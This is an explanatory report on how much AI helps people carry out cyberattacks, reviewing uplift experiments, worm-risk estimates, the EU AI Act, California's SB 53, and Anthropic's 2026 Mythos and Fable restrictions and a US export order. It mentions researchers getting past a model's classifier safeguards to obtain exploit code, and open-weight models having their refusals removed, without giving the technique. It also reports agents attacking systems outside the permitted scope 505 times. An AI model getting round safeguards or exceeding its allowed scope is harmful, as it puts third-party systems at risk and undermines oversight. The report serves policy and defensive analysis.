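An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 still has to use it effectively. Benchmarks and cyber ranges mostly test models alone, but a few experiments have measured how much models help people. RAND's experiment, commissioned by AISI, found little clear benefit, though the models it tested are now well out of date.

### What a model's own score leaves out

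A model that solves 70% of a set of puzzles may raise its user's score by much less than 70 percentage points. An expert could already solve most of them. A beginner may ask for the wrong thing, believe a wrong answer or give up when the model refuses. People can also help the model, for example by noticing that it is stuck, so the two together may do better than either alone.

An uplift study compares people with and without AI on the same tasks. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

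### RAND's experiment

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran between September 2025 and January 2026. (Jair Aguirre of RAND is not the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues for Tool AI.) The 157 participants were either novices or people with technical backgrounds. RAND excluded expert hackers because it wanted to know how AI affects less skilled attackers.

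Half the participants could use AI and half could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, and participants had to complete each one from beginning to end.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

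The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Suppose 30% of novices could finish the easiest chain unaided and AI raised this to 48%. An experiment would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and RAND had 157 participants in total, across both skill levels. The results on the harder chains are more informative, because far more people would have finished those chains if these models had turned ordinary people into capable attackers.

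AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Someone who would otherwise have quit in the first hour might keep going, but would still have most of the attack left to do.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because AI may have helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, and including their times would understate how much AI sped people up.

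Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker running an open-weight model with its refusals removed would avoid this delay.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities. They want regulators to require developers to report uplift. They want researchers to agree on standard tests and concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They advise companies to patch known flaws and expect attackers to be more persistent. They also propose a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would help show whether uplift in an experiment leads to attacks.

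### The same challenges with a 2026 agent

RAND's results now understate what AI can do for an attacker. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and used their models as chatbots.

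The researchers gave Claude Code instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is reasonable, but no novices took part in the second test, and someone without RAND's experience might not recognise a hung process or know what to do about it.

The retest changed both the model and the way people used it. A chatbot gives advice that the user has to understand and carry out, while an agent runs the commands and reads the results itself. Much of the improvement in results may have come from removing the novice from those steps, but the retest can't separate that effect from the effect of better models.

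Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress another had already made on the target, which saved time and money. This suggests that a half-repaired system may be easy for the next attacker's agent to enter, but it also means not every run started from scratch.

### Practised testers with a coding agent

A later experiment found much larger benefits for people who already had some skill. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's network with permission and report its weaknesses. The researchers matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. The other could use ordinary tools but no language model.

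Everyone had eight hours to attack a simulated company network, knowing only one address and which parts they were allowed to test. Security experts checked each reported weakness and scored it from 1 point, for minor information, to 8, for complete control of a machine or its main function.

| Result | With the agent (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
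| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Tested something out of bounds | 15 | 2 | Yes, 73 times |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both a higher score and more findings. However, the highest individual score was 158, by someone working without AI, compared with 135 for the best score with AI.

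The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got past the outer part of the network. It kept working on one web application, while a participant whose agent had stalled on the same application directed the agent to another one and got in. When another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

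These cases show how a person can help, but the comparison with the agent alone is weak because Yu and colleagues ran it alone only once. Seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to reach the internal network, so a few more solo runs might have succeeded.

Among those who got inside, people with AI found weaknesses on an average of 7.8 machines, and people without it on 8.0. Only three people without AI got that far, so the comparison is rough, but the agent seems to have helped mainly by getting more people inside.

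People using the agent also tended to attack the same way. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, a route that nobody using the agent managed to exploit. If many attackers rely on the same model, defenders may be able to stop a lot of them by closing the routes that model most often uses.

The experts rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses reported by people with AI, compared with about 19% for people without it, based on the published totals. Reports made with AI were therefore only somewhat less reliable, but there were three times as many to check.

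### Novices or experts?

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill. "Script kiddies", who run attack programs that others wrote, could already carry out attacks they didn't understand. He thinks AI is quickly widening the gap between ability and skill, although he accepts that skilled people get better results from the tools.

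Two other studies compared people with different levels of skill. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts tried to work out what two programs did without their source code. Each participant had a language model built into the analysis software for one program, chosen at random, and no AI for the other. The researchers mainly recruited people who had used language models for this work before, so the novices were not complete beginners.

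Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking contest in November 2025. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the difference in their results may partly reflect which teams chose it. Hack The Box also sells security training, which its report recommends.

| Study | Less skilled people, or all teams | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|
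| RAND's trial | 18 points more finished the easiest chain | 5 points more finished it |
| Basque and colleagues | Rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to the experts' level | Almost no change |
| Hack The Box | Solved 3.2 times as much; 1.4 times as fast | Top 5% solved 1.69 times as much; 4.1 times as fast |
| Yu and colleagues | Not tested | Average score 2.5 times as high |

AI usually helps novices more than experts when the measure is whether they can complete a task at all. Experts can already do most of these tasks, so AI mainly lets them do more in the same time. Hack The Box's results show both patterns, but its figure for the fastest AI teams covers only six teams (5% of 120), so it could depend on one or two of them.

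AI sometimes made experts worse. In Basque and colleagues' study, some experts lost time on vulnerabilities that the model had hallucinated. The experts in that study used models from 2024 and 2025 to read code, while Yu and colleagues' testers had a 2026 agent that could also act on what it found. This difference may be why the testers gained so much more.

The data therefore support part of Schneier's argument. General models help novices with bounded tasks, and an agent can now complete some exercises that novices previously failed. No experiment has yet shown a novice using AI to break into a network that somebody is actively defending. Experienced people also gain a lot from agents, so AI is not simply closing the gap between them and beginners.

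Schneier adds that long professional training teaches people ethics along with skills, so people who get the ability without the training are more dangerous. This argument is more convincing for his examples of doctors and engineers than for hackers, many of whom taught themselves. Even so, a larger group of capable people will probably include more who want to cause harm.

### The comparison nobody has made

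None of these experiments gave one group a specialised security tool and another a general model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes close to testing a specialised tool by following one novice who used CAI, an agent framework made for security work, on a contest that 29 people had entered the year before. It had one participant and no general model for comparison, so it can't show which kind of tool helps more.

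Yu and colleagues also surveyed people who do penetration testing, nearly all of them apparently in China. Of the 159 who used language models, 54% mainly used general coding agents and 21% mainly used agents made for penetration testing. This is some evidence that general agents are useful for the work, but people may prefer them because they already have them for programming. Agents made for security are also often scaffolds around general models, so the survey is a poor guide to how much it helps to train a model for security.

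A useful experiment would have at least three groups: one with ordinary tools, one that also had a narrow flaw-finder or exploit-writer, and one that had a general agent instead. It would need to include both novices and experts and record their progress at each stage of the attack. If one scarce skill is the main obstacle, the narrow tool should help experts nearly as much as the general agent does. Novices should gain much less from the narrow tool, because they would get stuck at other stages.

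To separate the effect of security training from that of breadth, researchers could add a fourth group that uses the same general model, further trained on security, in the same scaffold. Cost is probably one reason nobody has done this. Even the three-group version would need about 660 participants, with 110 people at each of two skill levels in every group.

### From uplift to harm

Even a large uplift need not cause much harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks the risk from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, into three parts: how many attackers are capable, how many of those are willing, and how much damage an attack would do. It focuses on worms that destroy or lock data.

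In a simplified version of this structure, group *i* has *Nᵢ* possible attackers, of whom a share *cᵢ* are capable. Each capable attacker has a chance *wᵢ* of launching a worm in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

$$P = 1-\prod_i(1-c_iw_i)^{N_i}.$$

Multiplying this by the average damage gives the expected harm from a first attack. That harm depends on who gains capability from AI. The few most capable states could already build such a worm, so AI would hardly change their *c*. But Halstead and Righetti's survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers became capable, and only one in 10,000 of those would attack in a year, the chance of an attack would still be about 22%. The one-in-10,000 figure for willingness is invented, and small changes in it would greatly alter the result.

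Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters about a similar case in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the necessary exploits with three months of full-time work. Using their model, they estimated the added damage at roughly $1–10 billion a year. These figures are rough guesses, because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack. No published uplift study has tested anything like three months of work on such difficult exploits.

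Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one narrow skill, developing very powerful exploits, seems to be the main obstacle. A specialised exploit-writing model could therefore be nearly as dangerous here as a general one. They contrast worms with espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, which require a much wider range of abilities, so general models should make more difference there.

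### What else limits attackers

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) objected in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers were treating success on capability tests as direct evidence of danger. Such tests don't show whether attackers would adopt a tool, or how much harm they would do with it. Adoption depends on whether the tool saves money, reaches more victims, suits unskilled users and gets past defences.

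Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Another organisation's count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, so making it easier changed little. Slow adoption may also explain the figures, as they acknowledge, and attackers have since used agents for much more than writing. The phishing figures are therefore a good reason to look for the real bottleneck, but they are weak evidence that the agents of 2026 will do little harm.

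A shortage of skilled attackers may be the main limit on many attacks. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that vulnerable organisations far outnumber the people trained to attack them. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that many companies are safe mainly because skilled attackers have better targets.

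Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning $10,000, making it worth $500 on average. If it takes a hacker 20 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $2,000 and the attack would lose money on average. If AI cut the work to 2 hours, the labour would cost $200 and the attack would be profitable, even with the same chance of success. AI that only makes experts faster can therefore put new victims at risk. This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest and the work of collecting the money, which AI may reduce less.

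Detection also limits attackers, but most of these experiments ignored it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the NCSC's observation in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Yu and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since people using the agent made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by people without it. Criminals have no permitted area, but each unnecessary attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them.

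An attacking agent's detectable mistakes help defenders only if someone is monitoring the network. A bank with a security team may catch a clumsy agent within minutes, but many of the small organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about have no one monitoring theirs. Cheaper attacks would newly expose these same organisations.

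## Laws and access rules that turn on generality: the EU AI Act and the 2026 limits on Mythos

The European Union in 2024 and California in 2025 chose to regulate large, general AI models before most of the evidence on AI and hacking existed. In 2026, Anthropic and then the US government instead restricted particular models because of what those models could do to other people's software.

### How the EU decides that a model is general

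The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The Act sets no minimum number of tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, including computer code, or turn text into images or video.

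A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. That is a low bar in 2026. Even gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model in AISLE's FreeBSD test, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and ability, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. After a public consultation, it decided that its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP were unrepresentative because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, so it changed the threshold.

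A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does only one kind of job. The guidelines give examples trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather. None concerns security, but the transcription model is a close parallel. It generates text, yet it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. By the same reasoning, a model that could only find flaws in code would be outside the definition, however good it was at finding them.

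### The higher threshold, and cyber offence

For most general-purpose models, the EU AI Act requires developers only to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The duties that bear on hacking apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes are as capable as the most advanced models and pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic requirements, but not from these duties.

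The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks for these models: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people and increasing the damage they can do, for example by automating vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. The EU therefore uses compute and generality to decide which developers must test their models for these particular abilities.

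These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), but a recall can't reach copies of an open-weight model on private machines.

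De Gregorio (2025) argues more broadly, in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, that rules relying on access controls, usage limits and monitoring suit closed models much better than open-weight ones. He was discussing the third draft of the Code, but his objection also applies to the final version. The duty to assess a model before release avoids this problem.

### California's version

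California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also defines the models it covers by generality. A "foundation model" is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's higher one.

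Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An operation like the 2025 espionage campaign would probably not fit this part of the definition, even if it had been that destructive, because people approved the main steps.

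### Two invented models

Suppose one company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large general model that writes and translates well but is poor at hacking. Another company uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 trillion tokens of code and security material. The second model can only find flaws and write exploits, but it does both very well.

| Question | Large general model | Small security model |
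|---|---|---|
| Is it general-purpose under the EU guidelines? | Yes | No |
| Does the EU presume systemic risk? | Yes | No |
| Must its developer assess cyber offence under the AI Act? | Yes | No |
| Could the Commission designate it as a systemic risk? | The presumption already applies | No, because it isn't general-purpose |
| Does SB 53 cover it? | No, it is below 10²⁶ | No |

The first company could contest the presumption, but weak hacking skills alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the model's other abilities also count. Testing the model for cyber offence would still be worthwhile, since Kimi K3 was poor at exploits but completed a simulated network attack.

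The second company has none of these duties, even though its model is more dangerous for cybersecurity. This example is extreme, because nobody has published a model this small, trained from scratch, that is so good at hacking. A company is more likely to adapt a general model, and the EU rules are loose there too. A model that uses 5 billion parameters at a time, like Microsoft's security model, would need about 330 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If it counted as general-purpose, its developer would have to complete the paperwork but not a cyber assessment, unless the Commission designated the model.

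A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model in this example, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could therefore use more compute for security training than the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model, and still not count as the modified model's provider.

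### What other law might cover the small model

The AI Act also has a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but finding or exploiting software flaws is not among them. Criminal law is more relevant. EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to outlaw the intentional distribution of programs designed mainly for hacking offences, if the distributor intends people to use them that way. This could apply to someone selling the model to ransomware gangs, but probably not to a company that sold or published it for defenders and did not intend the attacks that followed.

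Export law might also apply. The EU's dual-use regulation controls software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software". It is uncertain whether a model that writes exploits fits that description. The regulation also generally exempts software in the public domain, so publishing the model's weights might exempt it, even though publication would spread the ability further than a sale would.

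### Anthropic's own restriction

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 without needing a legal definition. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes offering the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company argued that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders should fix as many flaws as they could first. It also wanted to develop better safeguards before releasing a model of this kind to everyone.

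The model was restricted because it could write exploits, but the restriction also kept programmers outside the group from using it for ordinary coding, at which it was excellent.

Anthropic's later restrictions were more selective. In June it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block hacking requests. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers of access for verified security professionals. Martin reports that on 8 December the company said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

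### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

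The Commerce Department based the controls on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing export regulation also allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

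The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners worldwide. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

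The government gave little public explanation for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

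The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was back online the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

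Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. All eight it tried could, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order removed two models and left at least eight others that could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models. The government could still reasonably have worried that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would find a worse one.

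The June order targeted two named models over a cyber concern, but the department published no test that they had failed. Other developers couldn't tell from the order how capable a model had to be, or how weak its safeguards, to prompt such a letter. The EU's thresholds are crude, but a company can check them before it starts training.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Because breadth is one criterion, a bypass that unlocks a single kind of task would score lower than one that unlocks many. But a narrow bypass could still be serious if it unlocks a rare and valuable skill such as exploit writing.

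### Compute thresholds or capability tests

A compute threshold can apply to a model before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. If so, a law limited to models built for security would not have covered it, while a law covering every very large model would at least have required tests.

But compute is a poor measure of danger in a single field, especially since small models can match some of the largest models' results in finding flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that held for hacking, a developer could match a 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after sixteen months, and the EU's presumption would no longer apply to the new model. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary,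 but a lower threshold would also cover many harmless models.

Tests of ability measure something closer to the harm, but they come late, because the model must already exist, and by then someone inside the company may be using it or trying to steal it. The result also depends on which test the evaluator chooses. A rule covering models that can write complete V8 exploits would not have applied to Kimi K3, but a rule covering models that can complete "The Last Ones" would have. A model that fails a test can also pass it later if someone builds a better scaffold.

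The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, found that most developers' safety policies use capability thresholds. The two most common thresholds are whether a model greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can run a whole attack alone. Companies often describe the first with words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and each developer has to decide what those words mean. Whether models meet that threshold can also change within a year, since RAND's experiment found small benefits and later studies found much larger ones.

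Frontier Model Forum members suggest combining the two approaches by using compute to decide which models to examine, then comparing each of those with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This would exempt large models that add nothing new, but it would still miss the small security model, which falls below the compute threshold.

De Gregorio would instead regulate particular dangerous abilities, such as consistently writing exploits for critical vulnerabilities, in any kind of model. A law could do this by keeping the compute threshold and adding a second trigger for models of any size that a developer has trained to write exploits. The second trigger would cover the small security model, but it would also burden universities and small security companies, which build such models for legitimate reasons, and criminals would ignore it. It therefore seems most useful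 for models that a legitimate developer is about to publish.

### Giving defenders better access

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, a proposal to give defenders earlier or fuller access to dangerous abilities than everyone else. Developers would release low-risk tools to everyone, give verified defenders access to more powerful ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few organisations under close supervision. Unlike an ordinary restriction, differential access also aims to get defenders to use the tools, through early access, free credits or help with installation.

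The first difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. Security testers and criminals ask for similar help, so the developer has to check the person or organisation instead of the request. These checks take time, and approved organisations become targets. Attackers have already tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by breaking into AI companies.

Choosing the best-prepared organisations also leaves out many of those most at risk. A hospital running old software may have nobody who could use Mythos, and its security may be too poor for a developer to trust it with the model. One answer is to give access to the companies that supply its software, since their fixes reach every customer. Another is for a trusted team to test the hospital's systems and hand over the results without sharing the model. Both still depend on the hospital installing the fixes.

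Tying access to nationality makes the problem worse. The first partners to regain Mythos 5 in June were American organisations, although criminals attack companies everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allied countries can end up without the best models for defence while facing attackers who have nearly equivalent ones. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* uses the leading models to track how skills such as finding vulnerabilities are developing. He worried that restricting American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what comes next.

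Defenders also have limited time to benefit. Open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind closed ones, and Martin reports an NCSC forecast that open-weight models will probably have the abilities of today's most advanced closed models in 2027. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in April and repairs it in May, and users install the repair, the flaw is of little use to an attacker who downloads an equally capable model in the autumn.
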